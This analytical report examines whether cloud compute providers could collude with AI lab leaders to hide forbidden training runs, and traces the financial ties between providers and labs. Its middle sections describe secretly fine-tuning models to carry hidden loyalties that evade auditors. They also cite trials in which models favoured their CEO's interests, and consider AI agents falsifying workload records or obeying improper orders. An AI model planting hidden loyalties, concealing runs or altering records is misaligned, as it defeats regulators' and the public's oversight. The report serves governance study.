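# Collusion between the leaders of AI labs and of their compute providers

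## How a compute provider can act as a check on an AI lab's leaders

An AI lab is a company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A compute provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, supplies a lab with the chips and data centres it uses to train and run those models. The leaders of a lab and its provider would be colluding if they agreed, explicitly or tacitly, that the provider's leaders would help the lab's leaders break the rules on how models may be trained, or hide that they had done so. A provider can act as a check on a lab's leaders because it is one of the few outsiders that can notice a forbidden training run, and one of even fewer that can shut it down.

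### Training runs and training rules

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software gives the model many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly each time. Labs first pre-train the model, which gives it general knowledge and skill. Later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, shape its conduct, including what it refuses, whose instructions it follows and what goals it pursues. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the largest training runs need clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips, and labs often rent this capacity because building it costs so much up front.

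Training rules limit how a model may be trained and for what goals. Some come from law. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, applied to training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25. Other training rules come from a contract or from the lab's own published policy, such as a model specification, which describes how a model is supposed to behave.

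Most legal rules of this kind begin with a duty to report to the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the requirements on AI companies into four groups: giving notice before a frontier training run, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Outsiders can find a large data centre from satellite images and the power it draws from the grid, but governments depend largely on the company's own account of what happens inside.

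### Why a lab's own leaders are the hardest to bind

That account ultimately comes from the lab's leaders, the few executives and founders who can order a training run or overrule objections to it. Executives ordinarily appoint the employees who enforce a company's internal rules, set those employees' budgets and can dismiss them. These employees may therefore not enforce a rule against their boss that they would enforce against a junior researcher.

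Security planning tends to assume an insider with less power than a chief executive. In its table of people who might tamper with a model, *AI Integrity* (2026) lists an insider motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or a personal grievance, whose main constraint is having only one person's access and expertise. A chief executive does not face that constraint because they can have others grant them access and can assign a team to the work.

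In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They argue that a lab's chief executive could demand unmonitored access to its strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability, and that senior figures could direct computing power to their own projects. Employees would struggle to prevent either move, even if they wanted to.

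Until recently, leaders at least needed those employees to do the work, so the employees could constrain them by refusing. That protection is weakening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the labs' own figures. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code that enters its codebase, and by August 2026 they led 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. Humans still decide whether to start a costly run or release a model, but those humans are chief executives, chief scientists and other senior staff.

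It is doubtful whether AI agents would refuse an improper order as a conscientious employee might. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the organisation's expense. This suggests that automated staff may not restrain the person at the top, but the result is only suggestive because recommending investments is very different from carrying out a forbidden training run.

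### Secret loyalties

The most relevant breach here is training a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for dispositions that someone caused on purpose and that operators, auditors and users do not know about. This excludes models that openly follow their maker's published instructions and models that picked up strange goals by accident.

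In a scenario Forethought describes, a lab's chief executive replaces much of the research staff with AI systems that obey the chief executive, then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually governments and armed forces deploy models with this loyalty, and the person who gave the original order can use them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought the most likely beneficiary was an executive at a leading lab, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

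*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises work by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who gave openly available Qwen-2.5 models narrow secret loyalties by fine-tuning them to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from ordinary ones at realistic levels of access. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. Researchers don't yet know whether current methods could produce a model with a broader loyalty, one that decides for itself when and how to help its principal (the person it serves).

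The closest thing to a secret loyalty in a commercial product is the behaviour of Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the conference paper behind the research agenda, also cites the episode. It is an example of undisclosed favour towards one person, but it is not evidence that anyone planted it.

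In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that company leaders face a much higher technical hurdle than a head of state, who can gather power openly. Someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on stored weights. Records of the training data might also survive, and employees might look for evidence. A conspiracy would ideally include both the team that trains the model and the team that tests it, although the trainers could manage alone if they could read the testers' code.

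Davidson also suggested that the trainers might add an extra stage at the end of training and leave it out of the report. If the lab runs that stage on rented chips, the provider will hold workload records, which show which customer used which chips, when and for how long. The lab's chief executive can tell the lab's own staff to delete a log, but has no authority over the provider's staff. The provider's records are therefore some of the little evidence that the lab's leaders don't control. Their value is modest, because a short fine-tuning job looks much like any other and a provider cannot ordinarily see what a job is for.

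### The four roles proposed for providers

Heim and co-authors made the fullest case for using compute providers as a check on AI labs. They argued that self-reporting is weak and pointed to industries in which governments already rely on private firms to monitor their customers. Banks, for example, check identities and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines verify passengers and can refuse to board them. Large compute providers seemed to them well suited to similar work because they are far fewer than banks, each typically serves several AI firms, and they already collect usage data for billing.

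Heim and colleagues proposed four roles:

- Securer: the provider guards models and data against theft and attack, for example by controlling who can enter the data centre and reach its network.
- Record keeper: it stores selected information about customers and their use of chips, so that after an accident investigators can trace who trained the model responsible.
- Verifier: it checks what customers claim, for example by comparing the computing power a lab reports for a run with the amount the lab in fact used.
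- Enforcer: it restricts access for customers who break the rules, for example by refusing to supply a very large run until the lab proves that it has notified the government.

The securer's work does little to restrain a lab's own leaders, so the restraint has to come from the other three. The securer keeps outsiders away from models the leaders already control.

Heim and co-authors described this proposal as a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for implementation. The executive order then in force did only part of what they proposed. It required American labs to report their own large runs but specified no method for verifying the reports. Its customer checks for providers covered only foreign customers, so they did not apply to an American lab renting from an American company.

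Some objections to the proposal concern privacy and cost. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argues that identity checks on cloud customers clash with privacy rules. The paper also questions whether monitoring at the required scale would be legally or commercially viable. These objections seem answerable for frontier labs, because the customers are a handful of corporations and, as Heim and colleagues noted, laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals.

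*Beyond Training* (2026) relays a broader doubt from a critic named Alexander, who argues that control through cloud providers is partly obsolete because anyone can download the weights of capable models and run them in many places. This is a good argument about the use of models after release, but it applies less to the leaders of a frontier lab, who still need a great deal of computing power to train a new model.

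Incomplete records are a more serious problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers' existing data cover the core indicators a regulator would need, but each provider sees only its own customers and nothing a lab runs on its own machines. Software can classify a workload as AI training with fair accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. A lab could also spread a training run over several sites, which newer training methods make easier.

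### Three routes by which the check can fail

All of those objections assume an honest provider. But Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the lab and the provider are the same firm or close partners, because both benefit from fast progress in AI. Their examples in 2024 were Google, which builds data centres for its own models, and the partnerships of OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, which have close financial ties. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

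It helps to separate the ways in which a provider could come to fail, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The lab's leaders may secure the provider's silence with a side payment, which is anything of value given in exchange for it. This need not be cash. It could be a renewed contract or a rise in the value of shares that the provider holds in the lab. But the provider is still a separate company with its own interests, so a large enough fine for staying silent or reward for speaking up could still persuade it to speak up.

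The same person or company may control both the lab and its compute provider. In that case, nobody has to persuade an outsider to collude, because the provider isn't independent. Heim and co-authors wanted the rules to cover this case, so that a technology company could not avoid them by labelling its computing as internal. Even if the rules did apply, the lab's report and the records meant to confirm it would still come from people who answer to the same leadership.

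A government may also use orders, threats or favours to push both firms in the same direction. Governments do compel technology companies to act. Heim and colleagues cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens and companies to assist intelligence work if directed, and US surveillance orders that in 2022 required Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts. Both examples concern access to information, not breaches of training rules. State pressure still deserves separate treatment because most oversight schemes have the provider report to the government, which does little good if the government wanted the training run to happen.

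### Collusion and acquiescence

A provider can also fail as a check by acquiescing, which means that, without any agreement with the lab, it does not look or does not report what it sees. Suppose a provider's engineers notice a very large job that matches nothing the lab has announced. Ignoring the job because customers' business is private would be acquiescence, whereas it would be collusion if the provider's chief executive called the lab's chief executive and the two agreed on an innocent description for the records.

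From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a provider is colluding with a lab or respecting its privacy. Providers' terms of service generally promise not to open customers' data without permission, except to keep the machines running or where the law compels it. Not looking at a lab's data is therefore normal and often proper. A colluding provider can use the same promise as an excuse, so a regulator who finds that nobody looked will still have to find out why.

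There is no known, proven case of a compute provider colluding with a lab's leaders to break training rules, and Heim and co-authors cite none where they raise the danger. This is limited reassurance, because successful collusion would stay hidden and there have been few binding training rules to break, all of them recent. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Company filings and contracts record what each side stands to gain or lose. Recent disputes among labs, providers and governments suggest how these firms behave under pressure, and economists have studied when a monitor will accept a bribe to stay silent. In other industries, private firms have been paid for longer to monitor their own customers, and have sometimes failed.

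## Listing the ways a provider could help, and who would have to know

A compute provider can hide only what it knows, so the help it could give a lab's leaders depends on what it can see of the lab's work. It can see a lot about how much computing the lab does, but very little about why.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers charge by the chip-hour, or one chip running for one hour. Egan and Heim noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that providers can convert chip-hours into a total number of arithmetic operations, the unit governments have used in their training thresholds. A provider therefore knows roughly how much computing each customer has bought without opening the customer's files.

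The conversion is approximate. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's top speed gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The bill does not show the share of top speed that a job achieves, called its utilisation, or whether the customer trained one large model or several small ones.

Technical data can fill some of these gaps. Providers monitor their hardware for faults, their networks for congestion and attacks, and their power use to stay within each site's limit. A large training run tends to leave a recognisable pattern in this data, because thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange results. Inference, which means running a finished model for the public, usually uses smaller groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues judged in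 2024 that providers could probably recognise large jobs of both kinds, and could estimate how many operations each used.

Heim and co-authors also concluded that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not check finer details such as what data went into a model, whether the lab ran a particular safety test, or what goals the training rewarded. Confidential computing, which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, might eventually let a lab prove such details without revealing the rest, but they thought this needed more research.

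A provider can therefore police a rule about the size of a training run much more easily than a rule about its purpose. Training a secret loyalty into a model breaks a rule about purpose. A provider could establish at most, from its own data, that the lab ran an undeclared job.

### Four forms of help

The most passive way for a provider to help is to send its bills, keep the machines running and never compare the lab's usage with the training runs the lab has announced. The staff most likely to notice something odd are the capacity planners, who decide which customer gets which chips, and the data-centre engineers, who replace failed parts. Neither group ordinarily has a reason to ask what a job is for. The lab's notices to the government might not match its usage, but only someone who had both sets of figures would find out. Nobody at the provider has to know about the breach, because an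 executive may simply have decided against paying for a monitoring team.

Not reporting a very large job is different because someone at the provider has already noticed it. An engineer asks about the job, the question reaches a manager and perhaps the legal department, and someone there decides to take it no further. The provider also keeps supplying the chips, although Heim and colleagues describe cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible and already common. Everyone who handled the question knows it came up, though few may know the answer. Outside the company, the evidence would be the job's absence from the lab's list of declared runs. The provider's internal messages would be better evidence, but an investigator would need to know to ask for them.

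Keeping incomplete workload records takes more effort. A provider might leave a job out, describe it vaguely or delete the details early. Early deletion can look routine, since providers generally keep data only as long as the law or their business requires. Omitting a large job is harder, because billing systems, scheduling software, fault monitors and power meters all record it for different reasons. Finance staff might find a payment with no matching service, and engineers might find supposedly idle machines drawing full power.

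Some records kept outside the provider would also be inconsistent with such a gap. The electricity supplier has its own meter readings, and the lab's accounts should show what it paid. Heim and co-authors mention an EU directive under which operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use and data traffic. These reports cover the whole data centre, so they could reveal that a very large job had been left out, but probably not a small one.

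The most active form of help is to vouch falsely for the lab to a third party, such as a regulator or an auditor. Suppose a lab reports that it used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to trigger a reporting rule. If the provider's leaders knew this was false but wanted to confirm it anyway, they would need someone to prepare the figures and someone with authority to sign them, and a lawyer would probably review the statement. The provider's workload records would contradict the statement unless someone had changed those too. If the lab had split its work between providers, the other provider's records might also contradict it.

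A lab's leaders would want no more help than they need, since more active help involves more people and leaves more evidence. As long as nobody questions the provider, its ordinary lack of curiosity about what the lab is doing may be enough. If a regulator can demand a signed answer, the provider has to tell the truth, refuse, or lie in writing. A duty to answer would therefore make collusion riskier for the provider, even if its leaders were willing to collude.

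### Which training runs the staff would notice

How much help the lab needs also depends on the size of the forbidden run. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the former US executive order, on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

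A run that needs about 69.4 million chip-hours would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run 1% of that size needs about 694,000 chip-hours, which 10,000 chips would complete in just under three days.

The provider's staff would almost certainly notice the larger run. Someone has to assign 100,000 chips to it and link them together, and engineers will replace many failed chips over a month. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the run needs about 140 megawatts. But frontier labs routinely train large models, so a forbidden run would look ordinary to anyone who did not know which runs the lab had declared.

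Staff would probably not notice the smaller run. A lab that already rents hundreds of thousands of chips could run it on capacity it had reserved, without asking the provider for anything. The run would barely show in the lab's spending either. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $1.4 million, or 0.014% of that sum, and the larger one about $139 million, or 1.4%.

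Smaller runs can still do serious harm. Lamerton and Roger planted secret loyalties by fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch. The lab's leaders may not need the provider to collude in such a run, at least until someone asks what it was, because the provider normally leaves customers' work alone.

The larger run is no longer typical even of frontier training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases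 they used considerably less" and notes that the operation counts include post-training.

backslashN took this as bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. That conclusion is reasonable, although another commentator replied that a statement about most models leaves room for the very largest to have used more. Anthropic itself now thinks the threshold is too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models, and that since June Anthropic had recommended 10^25. On the chips in the example, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for 29 days. A provider that watched only for jobs on 100,000 chips would miss it.

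### How many people could keep the secret

If the help does require people to know, the risk of exposure depends on how many there are and how likely each is to talk. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this. Grimes assumed that every person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. People act independently, and one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. If the number of people, N, stays constant, the chance L that the secret comes out within t years is:

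L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one talks, and the exponential turns this yearly rate into a chance over t years. When the numbers are small, the result is close to p × N × t, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The third was a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. For each, Grimes took the number of staff and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, and solved for p.

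PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, from 30,000 staff and six years. Grimes adopted this as the best case for conspirators. The FBI case, with 500 staff and six years, gave a rate about 60 times higher. The formula gives these results for two sizes of group:

| People who know | Rate per person | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
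| 20 | PRISM | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 20 | FBI | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | PRISM | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | FBI | 20% | 89% |

Grimes wanted to show that very large conspiracies are implausible. A faked Moon landing, which he assumed would involve all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, would have a 95% chance of exposure within four years. The same arithmetic gives much less reason to expect exposure when only a handful of executives and engineers are involved. At the PRISM rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. Grimes thought that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them.

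### How far to trust the leak estimate

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that these estimates are close to worthless. One of his objections is that Grimes looked only at secrets that had come out. Nobody knows how many conspiracies have stayed secret, and if many have, the true rate of exposure is lower than Grimes's cases suggest.

Another objection is that Grimes divided the risk among everyone who worked for the institution, although few of them can have known the secret, which makes the rate per person too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had understood PRISM, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged the problem and chose the large number deliberately to favour the conspirators. He also thought the effect of this choice probably outweighed any bias from studying only exposed cases. He may be right,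 but three cases are too few to tell.

Hagen also disputes the dates. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret as lasting 25 years, from when doctors knew that penicillin worked, but the deception had lasted 40. Correcting this makes little difference to the calculation, lowering the Tuskegee rate from about 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), does not provide an independent check because it reused essentially the same best-case rate.

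Hagen's most useful objection for judging a compute provider is that leaks often fail to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported the claim and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failings, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Snowden had more effect than earlier NSA whistleblowers because he brought proof. An engineer at a compute provider who saw something suspicious would likewise need workload records to prove that the job ran, and even those would not reveal its purpose.

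These cases also affect who belongs in the count. Hagen cites an argument by the philosopher M. Dentith that none of the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had taken part in them. They came across the evidence at or through their work. A provider's leaders would therefore have to worry about every employee who could recognise the breach, as well as the people they had asked for help. But many employees could handle a forbidden job without understanding what it was, so they could not deliberately expose it. The 1,000 people in the table would have to know about the breach, which is a much stricter condition than working in the same data centre.

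For provider staff who do understand, even the FBI rate may be far too low. NSA employees who went outside official channels risked their careers and freedom, and the government prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake, after he gave information to a reporter. An engineer who could report to a regulator under the protection of whistleblower law would risk much less. For a group of 20 to face a 10% chance of exposure each year, each member would need about a 0.55% chance of exposing the secret, roughly 23 times the FBI rate and 1,400 times the PRISM rate. That seems plausible for people who have proof and a safe place to take it, but this is a guess. Leaders would also choose their 20 accomplices for loyalty, which would lower the rate.

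### When AI agents replace the provider's staff

Automation could reduce the number of people who have to know. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists setting up infrastructure and overseeing training among the engineering tasks in building a frontier model, and describes AI as speeding up this work. It is about a lab, but a provider's employees do similar work when they allocate chips, watch for faults and check bills. If AI agents took over these tasks, fewer people would see an unexplained job and wonder about it.

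In Grimes's model, cutting the number of people who know from 1,000 to 20 lowers the yearly chance of exposure about fiftyfold at the PRISM rate, and from 20% to 0.5% at the FBI rate. This cut would matter most for the active forms of help. Altering records or preparing a false statement now requires specialists who would recognise what they were doing. An executive with enough access might instead instruct an AI agent to do it. The agent might refuse or report the order, but the *Loyalty Capture* trials give little reason to count on either.

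Agents do leave records, including their instructions and actions. These could be better evidence than an employee's memory if someone independent could read them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee AI agents, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would help outsiders check a lab's agents, but a provider's agents would need similar scrutiny.

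Automation could also make it easier for a provider to check what a lab is running. An agent could do the tedious work of comparing every large job with the lab's declared runs, and send any mismatch to someone outside the company. If the results went only to the provider's leaders, they could ignore the mismatches, and fewer employees would know they had done so.

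## Tracing the money and shares between provider and lab

Whether a provider's leaders would ignore an unexplained training job depends partly on how closely their company's finances are tied to the lab's. Much of this information is public. Companies listed on a US stock exchange file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that wants to list must first publish a prospectus, which describes its finances, owners and main contracts. Anthropic published one in October 2026 and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so outsiders have to rely on its announcements and on Microsoft's filings.

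Six things are worth checking for any pair of companies: shares, votes, loans, purchase commitments, revenue shares and rights to be consulted. A pair can have a lot of one and almost none of another. Google DeepMind and its data centres are under common control, since Google owns both, so there is little to trace.

### Shares

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after a reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. The percentage counts every option and convertible security as if it had already become a share. Microsoft still reported a 27% stake in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that.

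Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), using the final prospectus. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

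Google invested part of its money at the offering. Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, separately from the shares it sold to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers were Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which supply Anthropic or the companies that build its chips. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the split from the final prospectus. Google and NVIDIA each bought $10.0 billion, AMD bought $2.5 billion, TSMC's subsidiary bought $0.5 billion, and the other three bought $1.0 billion each.

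Microsoft therefore owns part of two competing labs and rents computing power to both. In the quarter to June 2026 it recorded gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Any assessment of Microsoft as a check on one lab should also consider its stake in the other.

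### Votes

Amazon and Google cannot use their Anthropic shares to choose its directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one and belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Class A shares, which the public bought, have one vote each. The co-founders hold just over half the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

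Class N shares are identical to Class A except that they carry no vote. They generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the lack of a vote need not lower the price Amazon or Google would get. A provider with no votes can still gain or lose billions of dollars as the lab's share price moves.

Recording shares and votes separately helps because they bear on different risks. Votes show whether the provider could control the lab or overrule its founders, while shares show how much the provider would lose if a scandal damaged the lab. On the public record, Anthropic's large providers have very little voting power and a very large financial interest.

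Less is public about OpenAI. Its October 2025 announcement gave the size and value of Microsoft's stake but did not mention voting rights.

### Loans and promised funding

Some of the largest claims on Anthropic are convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares. Amazon lent it $6.2 billion this way. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion Class N shares, at about $3.37 each. At $83 a share, that claim was worth about $152.8 billion.

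Amazon could not convert its whole investment into shares at once, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. Part of the investment converted into about 293 million shares at the offering, and the rest became new notes. These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in cash when they fall due. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

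The cap is a weak limit because Amazon can waive it, though it chose not to for the offering. Google's 14.99% cap works the same way, as Zinner notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's 14.6% stake is already above its 12% cap, probably because the cap is based on a wider count of shares than the headline percentage. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding, but would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. Anthropic would have about 18.1 billion shares if it issued all that its plans and contracts allow.

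The notes carry no interest. They also connect Amazon's lending to its other business with Anthropic. When the notes fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the principal by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements, instead of taking cash.

Amazon and Google have both promised Anthropic more money if certain conditions are met. Under an agreement signed in April 2026, Amazon would provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion by December 2030, depending on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties. Google could reduce that commitment by up to $10 billion if it bought shares at the offering. It used the option in full, which should leave about $10 billion.

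Chip suppliers lend too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $42 billion credit line from Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic. Anthropic can use the line only to pay its rent to Broadcom, so no cash changes hands. Interest is added to the debt at 9% a year, or 13% during a breach. The rent comes to about $125.2 billion over five years, and the credit line could cover about a third of it.

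Unpaid bills are also a form of credit. On 30 June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about a quarter of the $24.1 billion in revenue that Microsoft had recorded from OpenAI over the previous year.

### Purchase commitments

A take-or-pay commitment requires the lab to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If the minimum were $10 billion and the lab used $7 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $3 billion.

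Anthropic has commitments of this kind to all three of the largest cloud companies. Lichtenberg puts the Google minimum at about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, and the Amazon minimum at $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. Cape Fear Advisors puts the Microsoft minimum at $47.2 billion through June 2033. The three add up to $278.5 billion. The first public version of the prospectus, less than a month earlier, had lower figures for Google ($114.5 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion).

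Zinner reports that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, although Anthropic can cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives.

Larger totals in the press include other kinds of commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The $475 billion includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI subsidiary, under contracts that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. The $278.5 billion is therefore a better measure of what Anthropic owes the three big providers whether or not it uses their services.

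In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The announcement gave no end date and did not explain what OpenAI would owe if it bought less. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new computing contracts before a rival could.

OpenAI buys from other suppliers too. Amazon announced with its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. Anthropic is to get up to five gigawatts of capacity on the same family of chips. Amazon, like Microsoft, therefore supplies both labs.

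An investment's terms can link it to a cloud contract even when the company presents the two as separate decisions. Under the April agreement, Amazon's next $15 billion for Anthropic depends on computing milestones. Amazon also holds notes that it can recover by paying smaller commercial bills. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had described its investment as separate from the commercial relationship, which is hard to reconcile with these terms.

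The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found similar links in earlier contracts after ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff called "circular spending", in which a provider invested in a lab and the lab committed to spend a large part of the money on the provider's cloud. One provider listed the size of the cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. One also noted that its risk was limited, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

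### Revenue shares and sales fees

A revenue share gives the provider part of what the lab earns from customers. OpenAI pays one to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 agreement, payments would have continued until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would instead run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. It published neither the percentage nor the cap. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

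The cap limits Microsoft's future income from this source, but as a shareholder Microsoft would still gain from OpenAI's growth. Under the April agreement, OpenAI may also now sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which lasts through 2032, is no longer exclusive.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money from Anthropic's sales. Many customers buy Claude through an existing account with one of these companies, which keeps a fee. According to Lichtenberg, these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. The fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

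These sales also let cloud providers see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run, as Anthropic warned investors. That information is useful to a provider that sells a rival model, but it doesn't reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

### Rights to be consulted and informed

Some partnerships give the provider a say in the lab's affairs, or early knowledge of them, without voting rights. FTC staff found that at least one of the partnerships they studied let the provider's executives consult with or advise the lab. At least one required the lab to notify the provider before making important decisions. The staff thought such rights might let a provider influence a lab, but noted that companies had used them to differing extents.

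Microsoft's position at OpenAI is the best-documented example. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave the seat up in 2024. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Other terms restricted what a lab could do with its own products. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own service before the model was available on the provider's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for itself.

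The FTC's findings about technical access are more relevant to training rules. Several partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, such as its models, source code or training methods. At least one let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, where they might spend most of their working time. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

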